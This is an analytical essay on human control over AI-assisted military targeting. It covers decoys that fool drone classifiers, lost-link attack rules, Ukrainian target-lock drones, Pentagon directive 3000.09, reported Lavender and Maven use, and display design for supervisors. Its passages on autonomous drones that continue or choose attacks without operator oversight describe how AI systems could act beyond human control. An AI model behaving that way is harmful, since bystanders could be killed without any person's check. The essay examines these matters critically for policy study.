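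A confidence score gives little protection against deceptive inputs. It reflects how well a picture matches a learned pattern, and a deceptive picture can match the wrong pattern very well. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students could use the program's confidence sensibly because it was accurate. An opponent can make it inaccurate without changing anything on the screen. A supervisor who sees only the label and score has no way to notice the deception, but one who also has the raw image or a report from another kind of sensor may notice it.

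Reliability figures from peaceful trials fail for a similar reason. Suppose that a classifier labels 99% of vehicles correctly in the open but only 40% when something partly covers them. If 5% of the vehicles in a trial are partly covered, the overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 96\%$$

An opponent who discovers the weakness can cover every vehicle, which lowers accuracy to 40% even though the software has not changed. The 96% was an average over the mix of vehicles in the trial, and the opponent now chooses the mix. The opponent can also look for conditions that the trial did not include, where accuracy is unknown.

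Backups also lose much of their value. If two drones each mislabel 4% of vehicles and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same vehicle only 0.16% of the time. But if both run the same software and look at the same covered vehicle, they may make the same mistake. One drone mislabels covered vehicles 60% of the time, so both could be wrong that often.

Deception can work by making a crew distrust its own system. A crew that has chased several decoys may dismiss the classifier's label on a real attacker, and retraining the classifier doesn't immediately restore the crew's trust in it.

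The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) addresses part of the problem. It lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure in weapons with automated functions, and requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Engineers must also be able to reprogram these systems quickly. If an autonomous weapon needed senior approval, a substantial change in the expected countermeasures can mean that it needs approval again, so under these rules a good test result is valid only for the opponent the testers had in mind.

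The directive also calls for technology that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. In his annotated reading, Scharre (2023) points out that this requirement is new and often hard to meet with deep learning systems. If engineers can't explain why a classifier chose a label, they will find it hard to predict which disguises will fool it.

### Four rules for a lost link

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a military truck, and the link fails 60 seconds before the drone reaches it. Twenty seconds later, a bus pulls up beside the truck. The operator would probably call off the attack, but can no longer see the bus or send an order.

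| Rule | Likely result for the bus | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the attack | Safe, unless the drone comes down nearby | An opponent can protect any truck by jamming |
| Return to base | Safe | The drone needs working navigation, and may lead the opponent to its crew |
| Continue on the approved target | The explosion probably hits the passengers | The operator's judgement is a minute old at impact |
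| Continue within narrower limits | Safe if a limit ends the attack in time | The drone has to detect that it has reached a limit |

Stopping and returning both give up the attack, but returning also gives the link time to recover so that the operator can look again. Some designs combine rules. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone from the Estonian company KrattWorks that can respond to lost satellite navigation by going home or by flying through the jammed area until the signal returns. This rule covers lost navigation rather than a lost operator link, but the two often fail together.

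If the drone continues on the approved target, it may hit the truck as intended but also kill people on the bus. The bus may instead enter the tracker's gate, creating the same association problem a radar has with two aircraft close together. If the tracker picks the wrong match, the drone will dive at the bus while treating it as the truck the operator approved.

Narrower limits could deal with both. The drone might break off if the link has been down for 30 seconds, if two objects share the gate, or if anything new has come within 50 metres of the truck. The time limit would end this attack 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the drone had noticed the bus. But if the link had failed only 20 seconds before impact, the time limit would not apply. The distance limit would still work if the camera detected the bus, even without recognising it as a bus. An opponent could exploit this limit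 by parking an empty car beside each truck, so commanders who adopt it must accept some lost attacks.

Under a rule the US Department of Defense set in 2012, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms could, if communications failed, engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. In the example, a drone could follow this rule and still kill the passengers, because the operator had selected the truck as the target.

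The 2023 directive no longer contains that sentence. It requires systems to complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If a system can't do so, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. If the link is down, it can only end the attack. This rule protects the passengers better than the 2012 sentence did, but only if somebody has turned "no bystanders" into a limit that the drone can check.

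### Drones that hold a target in Ukraine

Jamming has made lost communications a routine problem along the front in Ukraine. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that countless drones on both sides have crashed before reaching their targets. By November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of systems that let a drone finish an attack without its pilot, and had installed some of them in thousands of drones. Russia has deployed the technology too. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a version in which the drone stores an image of the target and locks onto it, even if the target is moving.

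With this function, known as target lock, a person approves a particular object during the approach. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report from August 2026, describes how the operator finds a target, selects it and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software. If jamming then interrupts the video or the command channel, the drone keeps going towards the marked target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the drone's own movements can also break the link. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates through Starlink, and its antenna may lose the satellite in a steep dive.

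C. J. Chivers of the New York Times describes one such attack in a report reposted online as *Ukranian Drones*. A pilot flipped a switch to release a Bumblebee drone from his control, and it lost its connection on the way down. It kept adjusting its heading and speed and hit an outside wall of a building that drones under human control had missed. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed any Russian soldiers. A building stays in place, so it was an easier target for the software than a truck in traffic, but people may enter a building after a pilot has approved it.

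Other pilots leave more of the selection to the software. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder about a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. He said his guidance system stores vehicle types, and if he sets a point two or three kilometres away from a car, the system adjusts to the car. In March 2025 the CSIS study put the average range of target recognition in combat at 1 kilometre, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Unless the software had improved a great deal by November, Mex may have been setting points before it could reliably recognise what was there.

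In *Знайшов*, an October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, Martyshchenko quotes someone delighted that AI can detect a target from a kilometre away when "you" may not see it at all. An operator who approves a box around something he cannot see is relying on the software's identification, even though he gives his approval before the drone acts.

People can also approve attacks much earlier. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used trucks to bring drones close to Russian airbases and said it hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine also said some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and set off their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had planned those attacks before the drones took off, but without a signal they could not check each drone's final target.

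One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describes a drone that an operator guides to an area and that searches for a target on its own after contact is lost. He warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

Human supervision varies most among interceptors. 24 Kanal's *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь* reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that new technology automates up to 95% of the process of intercepting an enemy drone. The operator designates the target, and the system does the rest. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes another interceptor, Octopus, designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each intercept. People approve the rules beforehand, and no one has to look at the individual target.

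Ukraine maintains that a human must make every decision to strike, and Zhluktenko said that all the systems now in use keep a person in the loop to a considerable extent. Both statements fit a drone that follows a marked truck, but they are harder to reconcile with Octopus or with a drone that searches an area after its link has failed.

Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, as saying that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. She calls this a three- or fourfold improvement, but her figures give a factor between 3.5 and 8. DroneXL (2026), a trade site summarising Chivers's investigation, reports a success rate of over 70% for attack drones from an operation run by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

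These figures are evidence that the software helps drones reach targets, but much weaker evidence that the drones reach the right ones, because a hit rate doesn't show how many of the targets were decoys or who was standing nearby. In the example of the truck and the bus, continuing on the approved target would count as a success.

### Whether jamming makes autonomy necessary

Supporters of onboard autonomy argue that a drone that needs a continuous link is useless against an opponent who can cut that link. Russia is also trying to disrupt the links that have been hardest to jam. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Russia has placed Starlink jammers, each with a potential coverage of 20 square kilometres, along some of its main supply routes. In theory, a drone that entered one of these areas would lose contact with its remote operator and might crash. Even if it kept flying, the operator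 could not control it without a fallback.

The Cipher Brief makes a stronger version of this argument for air defence. It contends that requiring approval for every intercept during a mass drone attack could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. The earlier arithmetic supports this on timing, since an operator who needs 12 seconds per check can't review four missiles in 35 seconds, but it doesn't show that the system will label targets correctly.

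Fibre-optic drones are another remedy for jamming. They trail a thin cable that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot can remain in control until impact. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Their success is evidence against the claim that jamming makes autonomy the only option. But the cable limits range and can snag or break, so it is no help on a 200-kilometre flight. War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, notes that countermeasures to fibre-optic drones are in development and predicts that AI targeting will be the next phase.

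The opposing argument is that jamming makes autonomy less trustworthy just when commanders want it most. An opponent who jams the link can also disguise vehicles and put out decoys, so the software has to process the hardest cases while the person who might have recognised them is cut off. Its record in attacks where the link worked is a poor guide to these cases, partly because operators could still correct it.

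Both arguments can be right, and their weight depends on how long the drone is alone and what it may do in that time. Suppose that civilians come close to a target once every ten minutes on average, at random. The chance that at least one arrives within $t$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-t/10}$$

That is 0.8% for the last five seconds of a dive, 9.5% for the 60 seconds in the example, and 95% for a half-hour search. Target lock in the final seconds therefore adds little risk from new arrivals, if the operator identified the target properly and the tracker stays on it. On a longer flight, the drone needs limits it can check itself. If it chooses its own target after losing contact, it also needs a classifier that still works when someone is deliberately trying to deceive it.

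The American definitions have a similar dividing line. A weapon that homes in on a target an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous. A type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is too general to count as the operator's selection, so a drone that searches for any tank of that model is an autonomous weapon. It needs senior approval before development and again before use, unless one of the directive's exceptions applies.

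## When approving a target counts as controlling it

Under the American definitions, an operator's selection of a target counts no matter how little the operator knew about it. Officials often describe targeting as a whole in similar terms. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg's report as republished by NDTV. Control over what gets attacked depends on more than that person's approval.

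### Four premises

The argument that human approval secures human control needs four premises:

1. Authority: the approver has the right to say yes or no.
2. Evidence: the approver knows something about the target that the system alone did not supply.
3. Opportunity: the approver has the time and the means to refuse.
4. Effect: a refusal changes what happens.

If one of these conditions is not met, the order may still be signed, but the signature proves little about whether the approver controlled the decision. An approver without independent evidence, for instance, can only pass on the software's output.

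The four premises establish who made a decision, and all four can be true even when the decision is wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His sources may have influenced one another, since a sniper who expects the enemy is more likely to think he sees them. But Ramos could have held fire, and he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

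The table applies them to three cases.

| | Missile defence in a preset zone | Long list of nominated targets | Nomination from an outdated database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Held by whoever sets the rule | Usually clear | Usually clear |
| Evidence | About the kind of target, not the individual one | Often only the system's own summary | Several displays, but one old source |
| Opportunity | Hours beforehand, seconds at launch | Depends on staff and pace | Often ample |
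| Effect | Changing the rule affects every launch | Spares one target, and another may take its place | A refusal would stop the attack, but nothing prompts one |

### Approving a rule in advance

The earlier order let a battery in automatic mode engage ballistic missiles heading for the base between 02:00 and 06:00. The commander approved a rule rather than each launch, and he had hours to decide. He could find out whether civil flights used the zone and when friendly aircraft would return, and he could still narrow or cancel the order.

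Approving a rule gives a person control over a class of targets, but that control is only as good as the match between the class and what actually meets the rule. Ramos, who opposes removing people from lethal decisions in ground combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little to confuse the sensors. A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that automated air defences also work within a narrow envelope and that people set its limits in advance. The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 show that friendly jets can end up inside such an envelope.

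The commander's evidence also ages. Suppose that one friendly aircraft crosses the zone each night and that the classifier mistakes one in a thousand for a missile. The risk on the first night is 0.1%, which a commander expecting an attack might well accept. If staff renew the order for 100 nights without looking at it again, the chance of at least one such mistake is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} = 9.5\%$$

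Nobody may ever have considered that figure, although somebody approved the order every night.

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, has described a future in which AI determines what to hit. WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes his condition that people must be confident "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Trials and knowledge of the local airspace can give people some of that confidence in a missile defence system, but it is much harder to be confident in advance when the targets are people in a city.

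### Approving a long list

Target nomination means proposing an object, place or person for attack. Software that does this combines intelligence from many sources, picks out candidates and ranks them. A person then reviews the candidates, and their legal authority to do so is rarely in doubt.

An operator who approves a target may be unable to check the evidence for it. *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, published in July 2026 by Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, follows a fictional attack through six stages, from collecting data to assessing the damage. Airwars invented the case because real systems are secret, so it illustrates how control might be lost but does not show how often that happens. According to SecurityLab's summary, an operator might see a social media post that software has found and translated, with no chance to check the translation. Earlier steps have also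 filtered and classified everything else on the screen. Sophia Goodfriend, who co-wrote the report, argues that this is why "human in the loop" often creates a false sense of control.

A short calculation shows what independent evidence adds. Say that 90% of the nominations on a list are correct. A reviewer who rereads the system's summary has learned nothing new, so the chance remains 90%. Now let the reviewer consult a fresh source that supports 95% of correct nominations and 20% of wrong ones. If it supports the nomination, the chance that the nomination is correct rises to 98%. If it does not, the chance becomes

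$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.80} = 36\%$$

Only the reviewer with the fresh source has found a reason to refuse.

Refusing a target also has less effect when the list is long than when there is only one target. If an air force can attack 50 targets a day and the list holds 1,000, refusing one means the 51st is attacked instead. The refusal matters enormously to whoever is at the refused location, but there are still 50 attacks, and the software still supplies every candidate. To reduce the number of attacks, the approver would need the authority to keep aircraft on the ground. The War on the Rocks commentary mentions a related "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees, and therefore which ones the commander can approve.

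### Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, on an Israeli system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They described spending about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was male. They said officers knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

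The Israeli military denied this account. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

In both accounts, a tool of this name held information on suspected militants and people took the final decisions. The accounts differ on whether the software judged who was a militant and how seriously anyone checked. Several officers described the same practice, which is stronger evidence than one officer's account, but no public records support their figures. The military has a rule requiring analysts to carry out an independent examination, but officers might have ignored it. Hehir (2026) states as fact in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that operators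 in Gaza took "mere seconds" to approve a strike, but the military disputes this.

If the officers' figures are right and the error rate holds for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly. Spending only 20 seconds on each name would also be troubling because a list of suspects does not force a decision within seconds, as an incoming missile does. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours of work. At an hour each, 100 analysts could review them all in 37 ten-hour days. Individual targets may move at short notice, but the average time per name depends largely on how many analysts commanders assign and how fast they want strikes.

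### Maven and the war with Iran

During the 2026 war with Iran, the Maven Smart System helped US forces generate and prioritise targets, according to War on the Rocks. Palantir, an American software company, built the system, which ran Anthropic's language model Claude. Hehir, who campaigns on military AI for the Future of Life Institute, reports that American officials have confirmed using AI to assist airstrikes in Iran. The Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

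War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours, a widely cited figure for the war, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That would be true if one person made all the decisions, one after another. With 20 people working in parallel, each would have almost 29 minutes per target, and planners may have reviewed some targets months earlier. The thousand strikes may also include Israeli ones. Hehir writes that the United States and Israel together claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days, which also averages a thousand a day.

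Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether it was enough in Iran, partly because public accounts leave out the information needed to judge how much control the approvers had: how many targets Maven nominated, how long people examined them, what else they consulted and how many they rejected.

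### An outdated entry, and the school in Minab

An approver can have full authority, a whole day to decide and the ability to stop an attack, yet see no reason to stop it. Suppose a military database lists a building as a barracks, but the building has since become a clinic. The target file, the map and the software's nomination appear to confirm one another, but all three list it as a barracks because they draw on the same database entry.

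The age of the entry gives some idea of the risk. If 3% of such buildings change their use each year, the chance that an eight-year-old entry is out of date is

$$1 - 0.97^{8} = 22\%$$

A clerk with a card index could nominate the same clinic without AI. Software increases the scale of the mistake, because it can nominate every building in the database in one afternoon. It could also help find the error. NDTV reports that several targeting experts would like an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps, which could flag a mismatch for a person to review.

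The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, often comes up in this debate. The Pentagon announced an investigation, but Bloomberg's report in June gives no official conclusion about who chose the target, what data they used or whether software played any part.

According to press accounts, the elementary school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Bloomberg cites an estimate of 120 children killed, while Hehir writes of nearly 200 children and teachers. She says the incident "has been blamed primarily on human error" but does not identify who assigned that blame.

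Everything beyond that is inference. Because the school was next to a base, the attack could have resulted from an old record that treated both as one military site, a misread map, a wrong coordinate or a weapon that missed. The use of Maven elsewhere in the same war doesn't show that it nominated the school. Hehir takes Minab as a warning about acting quickly on faulty intelligence, which applies whether a person or a program produced the intelligence. The evidence described here gives no basis for attributing the strike to AI or for ruling out its involvement.

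Investigators may not always be able to answer these questions. After reports that AI-assisted strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, Hehir writes, the department said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Without a record of what the software proposed and what the approver saw, investigators can establish that someone had authority but not whether that person had independent evidence.

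### "Meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgment

Campaigners and many governments want a rule requiring *meaningful human control* over weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. Hehir's version includes clear human responsibility for every targeting decision, legal and ethical review before deployment, verified reliability, and strict limits on where, when and how a system may operate.

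The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which sets the American standard for autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." This differs from meaningful human control in three ways. First, "appropriate" has no fixed minimum, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for each system. Second, the requirement covers only what a design allows, so a crew could have the opportunity to exercise judgment and not take it. Third, the judgment may come when a commander chooses a weapon and an area, with nobody controlling the weapon afterward.

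The two standards are close on missile defence. A system that fires only at missiles, within a small zone and for a few hours, fits the American wording. It could also meet Hehir's conditions if someone takes responsibility for each engagement. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which she cites, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and such a system does not target people.

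The two standards differ more over the long list. The directive governs weapon systems, and a separate program that nominates targets for crewed aircraft is not obviously one. Even where the directive applies, the department could judge 20 seconds per name appropriate. It would be hard to call 20 seconds meaningful, although that standard doesn't set a minimum time either. With the outdated database, everyone involved could meet both standards on paper while relying on the same wrong entry. Hehir's demand for verified reliability comes closest to covering that case, if someone verifies the data as well as the software.

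The first version of Directive 3000.09, from 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as FAS reported at the time, and set conditions for developing and using such weapons. Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 revision for the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". He called the revision "not a major policy change", and Lawfare also found it close to the original in substance. Some officials describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official who said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities.

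The limits in this directive became more important in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an order under which the Pentagon was to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans, and the dispute went to court. If suppliers cannot set their own limits and no law forbids autonomous weapons as such, the directive, which the department can rewrite, is one of the few written limits left.

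### The 2026 doctrine and the promised directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at. It did not announce the change, but Bloomberg obtained the text and reported on it in June.

A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That resembles a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, but the published quotations do not make clear whether the monitor could stop an action in time. If not, the person would have evidence but no opportunity to act on it. The chapter also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Because this wording is conditional and appears in a chapter about the future, it shows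 where the Pentagon thinks targeting may be heading but does not by itself authorise any such system.

The same doctrine warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for the effects of an attack whatever tool they use. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, an earlier version of the Bloomberg story, adds that the Pentagon announced new tools on 25 June to "compress the time it takes to turn intelligence into informed options". The tools would offer options to commanders but would not select or strike targets themselves.

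On 5 June President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by a review every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which concerns authority. It also requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That bears on opportunity and effect, although correction after a missile has landed would also meet the definition. The memorandum does not require a person to have evidence from outside the system, and it does not use the phrase "human judgment". The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

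The deadline was 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon appears not to have publicly announced a new directive by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo on a new headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems, which should begin operating by October 2027. The article does not mention a new directive. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version known to be in force, though a newer one may exist, since the April doctrine also took two months to become public.

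Some military AI projects may not be following the Pentagon's softer rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten such projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, although if AI is to initiate actions while people monitor, someone has to notice when its accuracy declines. The office responsible for educating staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to generalise from, and several were at an early stage.

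### Britain and the United Nations

British targeting doctrine gives a commander two advisers. A War on the Rocks commentary explains that the legal adviser considers whether an attack would be lawful, while the policy adviser considers whether it should happen at all. In its example, an enemy commander is in a compound that forces could lawfully strike, but he is in secret contact with a group exploring a ceasefire. An approver who knows about this contact has evidence that a nomination system is likely to lack.

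In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase combines terms from both sides of the debate, since "context-appropriate" allows about as much discretion as the American standard.

That position may be changing. The Financial Times has reported that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war, according to one line in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*. This evidence is weak because it is second-hand, and "choose" could mean anything from ranking a list to opening fire. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that the British plans raise doubts about human control and that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. The second objection is also relevant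 to control, because a ministry that doesn't count mistaken killings is unlikely to learn which approvals were wrong.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". He wants a ban and had set 2026 as the target date for a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. By April 2026 there was still no binding agreement, though Hehir reports that 130 governments had declared support for one.

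The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have discussed the subject since 2014. They told their group of experts to finish its work in time for a review conference in 2026. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text that 130 governments support. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines, but the states that build the most advanced weapons might not join.

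### What faster selection can buy

Delay can also get people killed, because a battery that waits for approval may let a missile through, and a launcher that gets away may fire again. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* notes that the memo does not change the rules for operational use. It mostly speeds up paperwork, such as legal reviews, which staff should complete within ten days. Weighing the risk of delay is still a sound principle for targeting, because a review that counts only the harm from acting will seem safer than it is.

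Human review without AI also sets a low standard. Every person Ramos relied on was wrong, and he thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. In the April doctrine, the Pentagon likewise expects AI to check whether data from several platforms agree. War on the Rocks goes further and suggests a second AI that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a commander sees it. This could give the approver more information than an unaided review, as long as the second AI does not use the same database as the first. The commentary also says investigators must be able to audit these systems, since they cannot learn from a nomination that nobody can trace.

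Faster target preparation can improve control if the time saved goes to review. Suppose analysts spend 50 minutes assembling evidence on a target and a commander spends ten reviewing it. If software cuts the assembly to five minutes, the commander could spend 55 minutes on the review and still finish within the hour, or keep the review at ten minutes and get through four targets in that time. Both options keep a person in the loop, but only the longer review leaves time to phone someone who knows the area or look for a more recent photograph.

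In the war with Iran, the United States and Israel may have used much of the saved time to attack more targets. Hehir writes that the 4,000 targets of the first four days exceeded the total for the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. AI may not be the main reason, because the two countries were attacking a large state and had years to prepare target files. But a commander who wants to use the time saved by faster software for better checks has to limit the number of strikes or add reviewers, since the software will keep nominating targets regardless.

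## Designing displays and controls for supervisors

Extra review time helps only if the screen shows something the software has not taken into account. Designers therefore start with the decisions a supervisor has to make. They interview and observe operators and list the evidence each decision requires before choosing displays and controls.

### From decisions to a screen

Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, applied this method to a job that did not exist yet, in which one person supervises several unmanned vehicles on several missions. They had no one to observe, so they interviewed 27 people who had experience with existing unmanned vehicles and took the results from each group to the next.

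Six of them first corrected a draft chart of tasks. The researchers had made it from sticky notes so that people would feel free to rearrange it. Its rows were roles, such as vehicle operator and sensor operator, and its columns were monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. The chart described most tasks as problems to find, such as poor image quality, because operators mainly step in when something falls below an acceptable level.

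Thirteen people from a drone company then used coloured highlighters to mark who does each task today and who should do it in about 20 years. They had five options, which for an engine fault meant:

1. The person watches every gauge.
2. Software flags every abnormal reading, and the person sorts them.
3. Software flags a selection, which the person approves or dismisses.
4. Software decides which readings matter, and the person has a limited time to dismiss them.
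5. Software decides alone.

They marked most of today's tasks as done entirely by people. For the future, they assigned software much of the detecting and assessing but wanted people more involved in choosing what to do, especially when the stakes were high.

Finally, eight Air Force instructors considered what a supervisor would need to know about a problem the software had found. They wanted its type and severity on the screen immediately, and were willing to look up details such as how long it would probably last.

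The interviews also revealed faults in existing screens. Pilots of the Reaper drone get an alert when the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. The alert is the same for a cause that corrects itself and one that doesn't, so the pilot has to search other displays to find out which it is. Some operators wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase pens so they could see what had changed.

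Cook and Smallman asked experts about tasks and information instead of their favourite displays, because people's intuitions about displays are often wrong. They acknowledge that these experts had little experience working with automation, so the chart of future tasks is better used as a starting point for a prototype than as a forecast.

### What a track display should show

Naval officers judging an unknown aircraft have about twelve kinds of evidence to consider, according to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996). Two or three are rarely enough. Officers generally don't see an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000 feet, but they can infer little from an altitude in between. Iran Air 655 was at 12,950 feet when *Vincennes* fired. Its climb was the useful evidence, and a single altitude reading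 cannot show a climb.

The table lists the main questions about a track, and what it costs to answer each one on the screen.

| Supervisor's question | What to show | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Where did this label come from? | The sensor, person or unit that supplied it | Other units must send the source with the label |
| How old is the evidence? | Time since the last detection and the last IFF reply | Constantly changing numbers distract |
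| Does anything contradict the label? | Evidence for and against, and what is unknown | Reading it takes time |
| How certain is the position? | A circle that grows while the track coasts | Circles overlap when aircraft fly close together |
| Are the sensors working? | Current detection range in each direction, and the share of known friendly aircraft answering on IFF | A check can miss the fault, and the crew may trust it anyway |
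| What has changed? | A trail of past heights and positions, and recent changes of label | The crew looks away from the current picture to read it |

Showing six answers for each of 200 tracks would put 1,200 items on the screen. A better design puts a small warning mark on doubtful tracks and shows the rest when the operator selects a track. But operators have little reason to select a track that looks normal, so the software must mark any track whose label could have been corrupted, such as when two tracks cross.

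People also miss changes on much emptier screens. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* found considerable change blindness, the failure to notice a change while attention is elsewhere, on a naval display with only eight objects of interest. Adding a log of every change beside the radar picture can make the problem worse when operators have other tasks. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, people whose only job was to spot changes spent 11.5% of their viewing time on such a log. In a fuller air-warfare task, they spent only 2.4% on it, and having it made them more likely to miss changes.

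Extra information can fail to help even when it is accurate. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) asked ten people to judge which of three moving targets a cursor was following. A hidden person, standing in for an automated system, steered the cursor with a joystick. Participants were right 86.6% of the time with the screen alone, 84.7% when they could also see a joystick copying the steering movements, and 88.3% when they could feel those movements through their hand. Only the difference between seeing and feeling the movements was statistically significant, and the steering was least accurate in the runs with the visible joystick. Participants said they ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting.

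### The aid that followed *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* shoot-down led the US Navy to set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the decision aid the programme produced for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who make the main combat decisions together.

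An analysis of their work found that 87% of the exchanges about what was happening involved matching events to a familiar pattern, and 12% involved building a story to explain events that fitted no pattern. In tests with existing displays, experienced teams confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attached past events to the wrong track.

The designers intended the displays to reduce these errors. An arrow beside each track shows whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. A graph of height against distance replays the aircraft's path whenever an officer selects it. Alerts show their age instead of the clock time, so officers don't have to calculate it. For doubtful cases, a panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions behind it. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat may mean assuming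 that it carries a weapon. An officer who sees this assumption can send a friendly aircraft to check.

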